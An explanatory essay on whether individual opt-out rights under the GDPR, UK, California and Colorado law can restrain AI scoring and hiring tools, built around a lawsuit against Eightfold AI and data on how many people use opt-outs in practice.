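# Can individual opt-out rights constrain how AI systems treat people?

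## What an opt-out right is and how it could restrain an AI system

An opt-out right is a person's legal right to stop a use of their personal data, or of an automated system, that goes ahead unless they object. Privacy laws around the world contain such rights, usually alongside rights to see, correct and delete personal data. Opt-out rights matter for AI because organisations now use it to sort people. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2018), a study by Zuiderveen Borgesius for the Council of Europe, describes how employers use AI to select job applicants, banks use it to grant credit and set interest rates, and public bodies use it to decide who qualifies for benefits.

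Privacy scholars disagree about how much such rights can achieve. Solove (2023), in *The Limitations of Privacy Rights*, argues that a right gives each person only a small amount of power, so rights can achieve far less than lawmakers ask of them. Kaminski, in *The Case for Data Privacy Rights*, accepts that individual rights are not enough by themselves but argues that data privacy requires them.

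### What one applicant could refuse

In December 2025, Erin Kistler, who has about 19 years' experience in product and project management, applied for several jobs at PayPal. The link to the application form included the name of Eightfold AI, a Californian company whose software ranks applicants for employers. She got no interviews. In January 2026, she and another applicant, Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold on behalf of everyone in their position. Their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2026) alleges that Eightfold compiled reports on them that they could neither see nor correct.

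The parties agree that Eightfold scores candidates, but they dispute where the data come from. Eightfold (2025) says its matching model gives a candidate a score from 0 to 5, in half-point steps, that predicts how well they fit a particular job, so the same person gets different scores for different jobs. Kistler and Bhaumik allege that Eightfold draws on social media profiles, location data and records of internet activity. Eightfold answers that it uses data that candidates chose to share or that employers supplied, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green (2026). A federal judge heard argument on Eightfold's motion to dismiss the case on August 4, 2026, and had not ruled when the firm wrote some weeks later.

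If Kistler could refuse whatever she liked, she might limit collection by insisting that Eightfold use only her résumé. She might also refuse the sale of her data. The job site Indeed offers an opt-out from "selling" and from targeted advertising on its page *Your U.S. Privacy Rights*. Eightfold denies selling reports and calls itself a software company in a July 2026 brief, which the legal news service MLex summarised in *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case*. Or she might let Eightfold hold her data but not use it in a profile. According to the complaint, the company's privacy policy covers inferences about an applicant's "behavior, attitudes, intelligence, abilities, and aptitudes", which go well beyond what she typed into the form.

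If Kistler refused to let Eightfold train on her data, this would mostly affect other people. Eightfold's model learned from tens of millions of past pairings of candidates and jobs with known outcomes, and the plaintiffs allege that the company keeps each applicant's data and can use them to evaluate others. Withdrawing her record would barely change Kistler's own score, because that score depends on what the model learned from everyone else.

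She could also refuse the automated decision and ask PayPal to consider her without a score. Some employers offer a similar option. 8th Light, a software consultancy, tells candidates that they may opt out of AI processing at any time and that a trained recruiter reviews every application.

Kistler alleges that she had no such choice because she could not opt out "without compromising validity or competitiveness of her application". It is also unclear whom she should have asked, since Eightfold states in its *Privacy policy* that it has no direct relationship with the people whose data it processes for employers, unless they have accounts with it.

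### Profiling, automated decisions and defaults

Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines it to include predictions about performance at work, economic situation, health, reliability, behaviour and location. A score for how well someone fits a job clearly meets this definition, which the privacy professionals' association IAPP reproduces in its glossary entry *Automated Processing*.

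An automated decision is a narrower concept. It is a decision about a person that a system makes with no human involved, or with no human who really decides. Zuiderveen Borgesius contrasts a spam filter, which decides alone, with a bank employee who decides on a loan after looking at an AI system's credit assessment. The loan decision is only partly automated. He adds that the employee may "rubber stamp" the computer's recommendation because they lack time or skill, or don't want to take the blame.

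This distinction matters for Kistler. Several laws give people a right to refuse an automated decision, but not the score behind it. Article 22 of the GDPR, *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. California's new rules concern technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, according to *FSOR Appendix B*, the California Privacy Protection Agency's replies to public comments. Eightfold maintains that its model "does not replace human decision making" and that recruiters can hire anyone they choose. Kistler and Bhaumik allege that employers typically review only highly ranked candidates and often discard the rest before anyone looks at them. If Eightfold is right, there may be a profile but no automated decision to refuse. If the plaintiffs are right, the ranking decided the outcome for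 low-ranked applicants, even though recruiters could in theory have chosen them.

Under an opt-out rule, the use goes ahead by default, meaning that it happens if the person does nothing. Under an opt-in rule, it may start only after she agrees. Prohibitions and appeals resemble opt-outs, but a prohibition binds the operator (the company or public body that runs the system) whatever the person wants, and an appeal lets her contest a result after the system has produced it.

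| Rule | If the person does nothing | What she must do to be protected |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-out | The use goes ahead | Object |
| Opt-in | The use does not start | Withhold agreement |
| Prohibition | The use is unlawful | Nothing |
| Appeal | The decision stands | Contest it afterwards |

The Fair Credit Reporting Act, the statute at the centre of Kistler's case, mixes these devices. This 1970 US law covers the reports that companies supply about people for credit, insurance and employment. An applicant must authorise such a report before an employer obtains it, which is an opt-in. Reporting companies must leave out most adverse information more than seven years old, which is a prohibition and protects even applicants who have never heard of the Act. Before turning someone down because of a report, the employer must give her a copy and a chance to dispute it, which works much like an appeal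 but comes just before the decision becomes final. The court has been asked to decide whether any of these rules cover Eightfold.

An opt-in gives much stronger protection than an opt-out to people who never make a choice. For people who do choose, refusing may have the same consequences under both. A job applicant who withholds authorisation, for example, may lose the job just as surely as one who objects later.

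### Protecting the refuser and putting pressure on the operator

An opt-out right could restrain an AI system in two ways. It could protect the person who uses it. For example, Kistler could refuse the score and have a recruiter read her application. Or it could change how the operator treats everyone, including people who never refused anything. Evidence about one of these effects often has no bearing on the other.

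That broader pressure might come from lost data. One applicant's withdrawal has almost no effect on a model trained on tens of millions of records. But if a large or unusual group withdrew, the model could become less accurate, and the operator might then offer better terms to keep people in.

Cost is another source, and it can arise before anyone makes a request. *SoK* (Kwon, Corren and colleagues, 2023) reviews 201 studies, news articles and other sources on data rights under the GDPR. It reports that most companies spent between €1,000 and €50,000 preparing for the regulation, mainly on staff education and consultants. One listed machine-learning company reworked its data handling over six months with guidance from its legal team. By contrast, lawyers advised a health technology start-up against building any means of deletion, because it had no plans to let patients use that right. These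 examples concern how firms store and handle data, and do not show that any firm's model began to treat people differently.

Bad publicity can add to the pressure. Fortune (2026) named Microsoft and PayPal as Eightfold customers in its report on the lawsuit, and a company may spend some money to avoid such coverage.

A lawsuit is the clearest way for one person's use of a right to affect how an AI system treats everyone. Kistler and Bhaumik filed what FindLaw describes as a proposed class action, so their case could cover applicants who took no part in bringing it. Epstein Becker Green expects a ruling for them to create new compliance duties for any AI tool that compiles applicants' data from third-party sources, not just Eightfold's. Damages also grow with the size of the class. The Fair Credit Reporting Act allows $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation, so damages for a hypothetical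 class of 100,000 applicants with one such violation each would total between $10 million and $100 million. The suit relies on rights to authorise and dispute reports, but a law that let people sue over ignored opt-outs could work the same way.

Some scholars think an opt-out right may leave operators under less pressure than if it had never existed. Waldman (2022), in *Privacy's Rights Trap*, argues from the history of individual rights that they crowd out the structural reforms a problem needs. On this view, a legislature that has passed an opt-out considers the matter dealt with. Kaminski takes nearly the opposite position, that rights are themselves a component of governance and a law without them would be incomplete. Both could be correct about different laws, and much depends on whether anyone besides the individual can act on a violation.

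### The chain from a right to a result

Direct protection is easier to measure, because it depends on a series of steps that each person has to get through. She must know of the right. She must then try to use it and get to the end of the procedure. The operator must honour the request, and her treatment must change as a result. If each share counts only the people who passed the step before, the share of affected people whom the right protects is the product:

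protected share = know × try × complete × honoured × treatment changes

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system scores 10,000 people and 40% of them (4,000) know that they may refuse. A fifth of those people (800) try to, and 70% of those who try complete the request (560). The operator honours 70% of the completed requests (392). The person's treatment then changes in half of those cases, which is 196 people, or about 2% of the people scored.

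None of the five shares is extremely low, but together they leave almost nobody protected. The early steps also limit how much improving the later ones can help. Only 8% of those affected know about the right and try to use it, so it would protect only 8% even with flawless forms, full compliance and a real change for everyone who asked. Making every request easy enough to complete would raise the share protected from 2% to 2.8%, and doubling the share who try would raise it to 3.9%.

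Losses occur at each of the first four steps, though their size varies a lot with the right and the setting. Kwon and colleagues found that the right to avoid automated decisions is among the least known GDPR rights. In one pair of surveys they cite, about 40% of users expected to "definitely" use the right to deletion, but only about 15% had done so one to two years after it took effect. They also describe deletion buttons that users struggle to find and companies that disregarded requests to stop direct marketing. They provide much less evidence on the last step. The benefits to users they discuss are mainly lower perceived risk and changes in how much data people share, which don't show whether anyone got a fairer hearing.

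Multiplying shares from unrelated surveys can give the wrong answer, because people who know about a right probably care more about it than average and are more likely to use it. A low result also doesn't prove that the right has failed, since many people may be content with the score. If only 5% of applicants wanted to refuse and 2% succeeded, the right would work for two in five of those who wanted to refuse. Even when opting out changes how someone is treated, it may not help them. If PayPal's recruiters worked down a ranked list, an application without a score might end up at the bottom.

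The calculation also leaves out pressure on the operator. It counts each refusal as benefiting only the person who made it, but an operator can respond to the total number of refusals, a single lawsuit, or the prospect of one. Suppose the right creates a 10% chance, again an invented number, that the operator will improve the system for everyone. The expected share of people who benefit is then 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1, or about 12%, and most of that comes from the chance of a general improvement. Conversely, 40% of people could refuse successfully without changing how the operator treats the other 60%. A low opt-out rate therefore can't establish whether a right restrains a system, but anyone who relies on the broader effect needs evidence that operators do change course.

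### Four tests

The same four questions apply to an opt-out right and to any alternative, such as human review, audits or group lawsuits.

1. How many people does it reach? For an opt-out the chain above gives the answer. For a lawsuit or an audit, it is the number of people subject to the system that the court or the auditor examined.
2. Does it change the system's behaviour? New paperwork or a new settings page does not count unless the system goes on to score, rank or treat people differently.
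3. Does it help those who do nothing? Waldman argued in *The Data Economy is Political* (2021), a review of work by the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen, that giving one person some control over her own data can never address harms that arise from how companies use data about whole groups. Kistler's score, which depends on millions of other people's careers, is a fair example of the difficulty.
4. What does it cost the person? The cost includes time and attention, and sometimes the job or the loan itself. It can also include blame. When California's privacy regulator ran an advertisement telling consumers that the ball was in their court, Solove (2024) objected that people are ill-equipped to protect their own privacy and that others then fault them when they fail to do it.

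## Which AI decisions the law lets people refuse

Whether Kistler could refuse her score depends on where she lives, what the employer does with it and, in Europe, which legal ground the employer chose for using her data. Lawmakers wrote most of these laws with loan and job decisions in mind, so the examples below use both.

### Objecting to profiling under the GDPR

Article 21 of the GDPR, the closest thing in EU law to a general opt-out, lets people object at any time to the use of their data, including profiling. An organisation needs one of six legal grounds to process personal data, and the right to object applies to only two of them: a task in the public interest and the organisation's own "legitimate interests". If the organisation relies on consent, the person can withdraw it. If it relies on a contract, or on steps the person requested before signing one, the person can neither object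 nor withdraw. The organisation chooses the ground, so an employer could try to keep its scoring of applicants outside Article 21 by treating each application as a request for a contract.

The person must also give grounds relating to their "particular situation", and a general dislike of being scored probably won't be enough. An applicant might explain that a model trained on conventional careers will score her wrongly because of her four-year break for illness. The employer, which bears the burden of proof, must then stop unless it can show that it has compelling reasons that override her interests or that it needs the data for a legal claim. Until the dispute is resolved, Article 18 lets her require the employer to suspend most uses of the data.

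The GDPR gives people an unconditional right to refuse only for direct marketing. A person who objects doesn't have to give reasons, and the company must stop the marketing and any profiling it does for that purpose. A bad prediction in advertising usually does little harm, but it is much harder to refuse a score that may decide whether someone gets a job interview.

### Article 22: a right or a prohibition?

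Article 22 covers fewer cases than Article 21 but protects people more strongly. It gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's preamble gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without any human intervention. There are three exceptions. An organisation may take such a decision if

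- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person,
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards, or
- the person has explicitly consented.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person give their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Tighter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

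The contract exception matters most to companies, and it depends on the word "necessary". The EU's data protection authorities read that word strictly in their *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018), which say an automated decision isn't necessary if a less intrusive method would do the job. But they also say automated sifting may be necessary when a popular employer receives tens of thousands of applications and cannot practically draw up a shortlist without it, a situation common in modern recruitment.

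For years lawyers disagreed about whether Article 22 prohibits these decisions or only lets people refuse them. The wording suggests a right that someone has to invoke, as does the article's place in the chapter on individual rights, just after the right to object. But the exceptions suggest a prohibition, because an organisation would hardly need a person's explicit consent to make an automated decision if such decisions were lawful until someone objected. The difference matters in practice because a regulator can act on a breach of a prohibition even if the person affected never complained.

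The EU's data protection authorities read Article 22 as a prohibition, and so did the Court of Justice of the European Union in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. The court described it as a prohibition in principle, which a person does not need to invoke. On this reading, Article 22 contains no opt-out. Under the exceptions to the prohibition, people can opt in where the organisation relies on consent, and appeal the decision where it relies on a contract.

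### How "solely" narrows the right

Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't apply to a decision if a human really takes part in it. Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, token involvement isn't enough. The human must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. But a recruiter who meets that standard can still follow the machine's advice nearly every time, and the applicant has no claim under Article 22.

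Article 22 of the GDPR can cover some of the people a tool ranks and not others. Suppose a hiring tool ranks 1,000 applicants and a recruiter reads only the top 100. Article 22 covers the other 900, because the ranking alone rejected them. It doesn't cover the top 100, because a recruiter was involved, even though the same model scored them in the same way. That seems reasonable, since the people nobody considered need the protection most. But those 900 don't know their rank, and the employer can truthfully say that its recruiters make the hiring decisions.

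### What the Court decided about credit scores

A version of this problem arose in *SCHUFA*, where one company produced the score and another made the final decision. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, calculates the probability that someone will repay a debt and supplies the figure to lenders. A lender refused a woman a loan after getting her score, and she asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weighting of individual factors as a trade secret. It also argued that it made no decisions, because the lender did.

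The Court disagreed. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The Court reasoned that the law would otherwise have a gap, because the agency could say it had made no decision and the lender could not explain a calculation it had never seen.

The judgment is important for any company that sells scores, but the Court did not say how strong a lender's reliance on a score must be. It based its ruling on the German court's finding that a poor score almost always led to refusal of a consumer loan. Where lenders weigh a score against other evidence, someone would have to establish how much the score counted, which an applicant can't see from outside. The Court also expressed serious doubts about whether Germany's law on scoring met the conditions for the second exception,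 but left that for the German court to decide.

It is also unclear how far *SCHUFA* applies to hiring tools. SCHUFA decides how to use the data, which makes it a "controller" with its own duties under the GDPR. Eightfold says it processes applicants' data for employers. If a court agreed, the employer would carry the main duties under Article 22. The Court's reasoning about reliance could still help an applicant, because an employer that closely follows the tool's ranking would find it harder to argue that no automated decision took place.

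In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, the Court considered what people can find out about automated decisions. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. The GDPR entitles people in that position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court held that the agency must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result. If the agency claims a trade secret, it must show the disputed material to a regulator or court, which then decides how much she may see.

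This ruling gives people no new power to refuse. It should make the right to contest more useful, since someone who learns she was denied the contract because of an old, settled debt has something specific to dispute, although she learns this only after the denial.

### The United Kingdom drops the general prohibition

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now fully automate significant decisions on nearly any of the usual legal grounds, including legitimate interests. The old restrictions still largely apply to decisions that use sensitive data.

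In exchange, the Act requires the organisation to tell people about the decision, let them make representations, and let them obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", which is how the EU authorities had already interpreted "solely". Ministers can make regulations about which kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

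Little may change for an applicant who contests a rejection, because employers relying on the contract exception already owed her much the same safeguards. People who don't contest lose more, because a British employer used to need one of the three exceptions before it could let software reject them. Now it can do so if the safeguards are in place, unless it uses sensitive data.

### California's opt-out and its exceptions

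California, by contrast, created an opt-out from automated decisions. Its Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) applies to businesses above certain thresholds of revenue or data use and, unlike most US state privacy laws, covers job applicants and employees. The California Privacy Protection Agency wrote the detailed rules for automated decision-making technology (ADMT). Its board adopted them in July 2025, and they took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology (ADMT)*. Businesses have until January 1, 2027, to comply with the ADMT requirements.

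An applicant first has to show that the tool counts as automated decision-making technology (ADMT). A tool counts if it processes personal information and replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output to decide without human involvement. Under the rules, human involvement requires that the person deciding knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who clicks "reject" on everyone below a certain score would probably fail the analysis requirement.

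Next comes the type of decision. The rules cover decisions that provide or deny

- financial or lending services,
- housing,
- education,
- employment or contract work, including pay, promotion and dismissal, and
- healthcare.

If both conditions hold, the business must notify people before it uses the tool. The notice must explain the tool's purpose, how it reaches its output, how to opt out, and how the business will make the decision for people who opt out. The last item is unusually helpful because it lets people learn what refusing would involve before they choose it. If someone opts out after processing has begun, the business must stop within 15 business days.

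The exceptions remove much of this right. A business may deny an opt-out from any of these decisions if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the result. An employer or college may also deny an opt-out if it uses the tool solely to assess how well someone would perform in the job or course, provided that the tool works as intended and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. A similar exception covers tools that only assign work or set pay.

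The hiring exception seems especially generous because it covers predicting performance, which is the main reason employers buy ranking tools. Its conditions on accuracy and discrimination are sensible, but an applicant can't check whether the employer meets them. She would have to take the employer's word, or complain to a regulator and hope it investigates.

Earlier drafts covered much more. In the formal proposal of November 2024, ADMT included tools that "substantially facilitate" a human decision, for example by producing a score that a manager treats as a key factor. The proposal also let people opt out of some profiling for behavioural advertising, of systematic profiling at work and in public places, and of certain uses of their data to train such systems. The agency's revision of May 2025 removed all of these provisions. It also dropped insurance, criminal justice and essential goods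 such as groceries from the list of significant decisions, and the final rules expressly exclude advertising from that list. A separate part of the Act still lets Californians refuse the sale or sharing of their data for targeted advertising.

The change from "facilitate" to "replace" probably matters most for hiring. Eightfold's scores would very likely have been covered under the older wording, even if recruiters considered them carefully. Under the final wording, an employer does not have to give applicants a notice or an opt-out if its recruiters actually analyse the scores.

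### Colorado replaces duties with requests

Colorado's AI Act of 2024, the first comprehensive state law on AI in the United States, required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in high-risk systems and to assess the systems' impact. It never took effect. Industry objected to the burden, Elon Musk's company xAI sued, and on May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law replaces the duty of care and the impact assessments with notices and individual rights. It applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027, although the firm warned in May that xAI's lawsuit could delay it.

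Colorado's SB 26-189 reaches further than California's rules in one respect. It applies when a tool "materially influences" a decision, meaning that the tool's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking people. An employer therefore can't avoid the law by having a competent recruiter make the final decision. The law covers employment, education, lending, insurance, healthcare and essential public services. It also covers worse terms, such as a much higher interest rate, if they are likely to seriously restrict a person's access. It excludes some uses, including fraud prevention and cybersecurity.

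A company that uses a covered tool must tell people so beforehand. A public notice or a link in the application process is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain the decision and the tool's part in it. The person can then ask the company to correct inaccurate data and have a human reconsider the decision.

None of this lets anyone refuse the tool in advance, and the rights people have after a decision are limited. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the law does not require companies to correct opinions, predictions or scores, so a rejected applicant can correct a wrong job title but not the score. The company owes a human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a limit that could matter a lot when an employer has rejected 5,000 people. The reviewer must have the authority to override the decision, must look at the primary evidence and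 must not just defer to the machine. People cannot sue under the law. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and until 2030 must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation first.

On paper, the repealed duty of care would have protected even people who never made a request, because it required companies to look for discrimination in their systems whether or not anyone complained. Under the replacement, everyone gets a notice, but people have to ask for correction or review. Colorado's anti-discrimination law still applies to everyone, and SB 26-189 sets out how developers and users of a tool share liability under that law.

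Colorado's opt-out from profiling is in a different statute, the Colorado Privacy Act. This general privacy law lets consumers opt out of profiling used in decisions about loans, housing, insurance, education, employment, healthcare and other essentials. Under its regulations, a company must honour the opt-out if no human takes part in the decision, or if a human reviews the result without giving it meaningful consideration. The company may refuse if a human meaningfully considers the data or output and can change the outcome, as long as it gives the person certain information about the decision.

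This handles rubber-stamping better than the word "solely" does, because the opt-out still applies if a company adds a reviewer who approves everything. But the Act doesn't help people in Kistler's position in Colorado. Its list of decisions includes employment, but its definition of a consumer covers people acting in a personal or household capacity and excludes job applicants. SB 26-189 covers applicants but gives them no opt-out. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the new law also doesn't settle how the two statutes interact when both apply to a company.

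### The EU's attempt to rewrite Article 22

The European Commission wants to loosen Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws that it proposed in November 2025. The draft would replace people's right not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement that organisations may take such decisions only under the three existing exceptions. It would also allow a decision to count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it.

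AK Europa's *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026), a paper from the Austrian Chamber of Labour's Brussels office, describes this as abandoning a general prohibition. The new opening sentence alone would not do that, because automated decisions outside the three exceptions would still be unlawful. The change to the contract exception is more serious. At present, a bank that has loan officers must explain why it needs software to decide alone. Under the Commission's text, having loan officers would no longer count against the bank. Companies could then use the exception for many routine decisions, leaving people mainly with the right to contest them afterwards.

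Member states resisted the changes to Article 22 in the Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws. EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, welcomed a first compromise text that appeared to drop them (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). A lobbying letter of April 2026 about Germany's position, *Digitaler Omnibus DSGVO* (2026), complained that the second compromise text was practically identical to the current law and so missed the chance to allow more fully automated decisions.

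The next draft was the Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a presidency compromise text dated May 21. It restored the words about a person's right not to be subject to such decisions. But the accompanying recital, a passage that guides how courts read the law, appears to keep the Commission's main point that a company may automate a decision it needs for a contract even if a human could have made it. If that wording became law, the right would look the same as it does today, but the contract exception would be wider.

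*Digital Omnibus* (2026), by the industry association AAVIT, reports that the Council was due to settle its position in June but that a group of states led by Germany asked for more time. The Council agreed a negotiating mandate on October 21, 2026. Two news reports the next day, White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* and The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026), describe the mandate's provisions on the definition of personal data, cookies, sensitive data in AI systems and security incident reporting. Neither mentions Article 22. This is consistent with the Council having dropped the Commission's version of the article, but it is weak evidence, and a news report could easily leave out a change confined to a recital.

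Parliament has yet to agree its own position. Its industry and civil liberties committees share responsibility for the file, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The campaign website GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking* counts more than 1,000 amendments from members. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Parliament should reach a position in February 2027, after which the two institutions can start to negotiate. Until they agree and the new law takes effect, Article 22 stands as the Court interpreted it in *SCHUFA*. The same package covers browser signals for refusing tracking and the use of personal data to train AI, both of which raise different problems.

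### One hiring tool and one credit score

Suppose an employer uses a tool to rank applicants and its recruiters read only the applications near the top, while a lender relies heavily on a credit agency's score. The table shows what a rejected applicant could do in each place, assuming that neither system uses sensitive data and that the two laws due in January 2027 are in force.

| Law | Hiring tool | Credit score |
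|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 21 | Object for personal reasons, if the employer relies on legitimate interests | The same, against the agency or lender |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Challenge the rejection as unlawful, unless an exception applies; contest it if the exception is contract or consent | The same; producing the score is itself a decision |
| UK 2025 Act | Contest the rejection and get human intervention | The same |
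| California ADMT rules | Opt out, unless the employer uses the hiring or appeal exception | Usually nothing, because of exemptions for federally regulated data |
| Colorado Privacy Act | Nothing; job applicants are excluded | Usually nothing, because of similar exemptions |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Correct data and ask for human review | The same |

If a competent recruiter reads every application alongside its score and has full authority to ignore the score, Article 22, the UK safeguards and California's opt-out no longer apply. Only SB 26-189 clearly still does, provided the ranking affected the result, though the applicant may also be able to object under Article 21. Yet the recruiter may follow the ranking closely and reject the same people an automated system would have rejected. Whether her review improves the decisions depends on how she works, which these laws' definitions can only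 partly capture.

For credit decisions, the biggest difference is between Europe and the United States. The two American opt-outs mostly don't apply where federal law already does. The CCPA exempts credit reporting regulated by the Fair Credit Reporting Act and data covered by the main federal financial privacy law. The Colorado Privacy Act has similar exemptions and also exempts financial institutions themselves. Borrowers in these states can use their federal rights to see and dispute a credit report, but they cannot require a bank to decide without one.

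If the court in the Eightfold case finds that the company's rankings are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applicants would gain the right to authorise and dispute them. But the same finding could take the rankings outside California's new opt-out, because the CCPA's exemption for credit reporting also covers reports about a person's character and personal characteristics.

Applicants might not lose much by that, because many employers could use the hiring exception anyway. The opt-out would matter most when a tool does more than assess performance. If it also predicted how long an applicant would stay, or the lowest salary she would accept, the employer might no longer be using it "solely" to judge whether she could do the job. In that case, the employer would have to offer her either an opt-out or an appeal to a human, and could choose which.

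## How many people opt out

California's opt-out from automated decisions doesn't take effect until January 2027, so the best guide to how many people will use it is how many have used other opt-outs. Most published rates count only completed requests, so they combine the first three steps of the chain described earlier.

### Online advertising

In 2010, the American advertising industry set up AdChoices, a self-regulatory programme for ads based on people's browsing. These ads carry a small icon that links to a website where people can opt out. According to *Smart, Useful, Scary, Creepy*, an interview study of attitudes to such advertising, people can make this choice separately for each company.

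*Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising* (Johnson, Shriver and Du, 2020) measured the programme's uptake using transactions on an ad exchange, a marketplace where advertisers buy space on web pages. Only 0.23% of American ad impressions (single showings of an ad) came from users who had opted out. This figure only approximates the share of people who opted out, because people who browse more count for more. Evidence from the European Union and Canada, where the industry later introduced the same programme, was broadly similar.

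These refusals seem to put little pressure on the industry. In the same study, ads shown to people who had opted out sold for 52% less than comparable ads, a loss of about $8.58 in ad spending for each person who opted out. If 0.23% of users opted out, the loss would average about two cents across all users.

### Request counts under California law

California requires companies that handle the personal data of at least 10 million Californians in a year to publish how many privacy requests they receive. Paramount's *CCPA Metrics 2025* lists 9,456 opt-outs for that year, compared with 479 requests to delete data and 70 to see it. The accounting firm PwC reports 4,735 requests to stop the sale or sharing of data and 4,216 to limit the use of sensitive data.

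Neither company says how many people could have made a request, so neither count can be converted to a rate. Paramount doesn't check where people live, so its total includes people outside California, while PwC counts only Californians. Paramount's total also leaves out opt-outs made through third-party tools, because the company has no figures for them.

In *Data privacy requests metrics*, Kimberley and Zetoony reviewed the first year's counts from 52 Fortune 500 companies and found similar problems. Some companies may have counted only Californians' requests while others counted everyone's, and one technology company received 64% of all the requests.

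Outside the technology sector, companies that sold data and offered an opt-out received an average of 52,500 requests to stop selling it. If each company held data on at least 10 million Californians, the threshold for reporting, then on average at most roughly 0.5% of those people made a request.

### Apple's tracking prompt

In April 2021, Apple began requiring apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps. Until then, apps could track anyone who hadn't opted out. Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues (2026), in *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?*, describe the change as effectively a move from opt-out to opt-in. They add that users can stop apps from asking. An app that never asks isn't allowed to track. Anyone who sees the prompt has to choose, and refusing takes one tap.

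Many people refuse to be tracked. The analytics company Adjust found that 16% of users allowed tracking in May 2021 and 25% in 2022, according to the IAPP. By 2025, another analytics company, AppsFlyer, put the figure at just under 51% in France and 47% in Germany, according to IT Brief UK. Acceptance may well have risen, but the two companies measure different apps and countries, so their figures don't establish a trend.

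The acceptance rate can vary a lot depending on which devices are counted. The analytics service MyTracker found that 10% of new devices allowed tracking and 26% refused, while 53% to 56% never received a request. A company could therefore truthfully publish an acceptance rate of 10% for all new devices or about 28% for those whose owners made a choice.

### Health records in England and Australia

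England's national data opt-out prevents the use of a patient's confidential information for most research and planning, but not for their own care. Patients can opt out through the NHS app, on a website, or by phone, email or post, according to the NHS's *National Data Opt-Out*.

In May 2021, the government announced a central database of GP records, which prompted a public campaign to opt out. *NHS national data opt-outs* (Tazare, Henderson and colleagues, 2024) found that 1.34 million people opted out in the month to June 30, raising the rate from 2.77% to 4.97% of registered patients. The rate reached 5.39% that November and has changed little since. The latest figure, for May 31, 2026, is 5.62%.

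Publicity also affected which form people used. A separate opt-out covers GP records, and patients must submit a paper form to their practice to use it. According to medConfidential (2026), a group that campaigns for patients' control of their data, this was the opt-out that mattered for the 2021 database. Yet its rate rose by only about a quarter, to 3.3%, while the national rate more than doubled. The group says this happened because NHS England had clearly signposted only the national opt-out.

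Something similar may be happening with the Federated Data Platform, which the American company Palantir supplies to the NHS. A health minister told MPs that about 60,000 more people had used the national opt-out in four months, and that he was concerned about mistrust of Palantir (Stanciuc, 2026, *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt out*). But in April 2026 another minister said that the opt-out did not currently apply to the platform (Parallel Parliament, 2026, *NHS: Databases*). People who opted out because of Palantir have therefore stopped other uses of their data, but not its use in the platform.

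*Palantir NHS data platform* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 44,000 people had filed GDPR objections to the platform by the end of September 2026. That is about 0.08% of England's population, even after months of press coverage. The figure is one of very few public counts of people using the GDPR right to object.

The opt-out rate was higher for My Health Record, Australia's national system of electronic health records. The government created a record for everyone who didn't opt out between July 2018 and January 31, 2019. About 3% had opted out by September 2018, when a Senate inquiry heard that four in ten people still didn't know they would get a record (McDonald, 2018, *Opt-out rate for My Health Record just over three per cent*). By the deadline, 2,517,921 of 25,459,544 eligible people, or 9.9%, had opted out (iTnews, *Millions opt-out of My Health Record*).

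About 300,000 people had cancelled their new records within roughly four weeks of the deadline, according to GovTech Review's *The ins and outs of My Health Record*. SBS's *MyHealth opt-in and opt-out rates level* later reported that nearly as many people were opting back in as opting out. The system held more than 24.8 million records in February 2026, according to the Australian Digital Health Agency's *Statistics and Insights* (2026). The agency doesn't compare that total with the number of people now eligible, so 2019 is the last year with a usable opt-out rate.

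The table sets these rates side by side, from lowest to highest.

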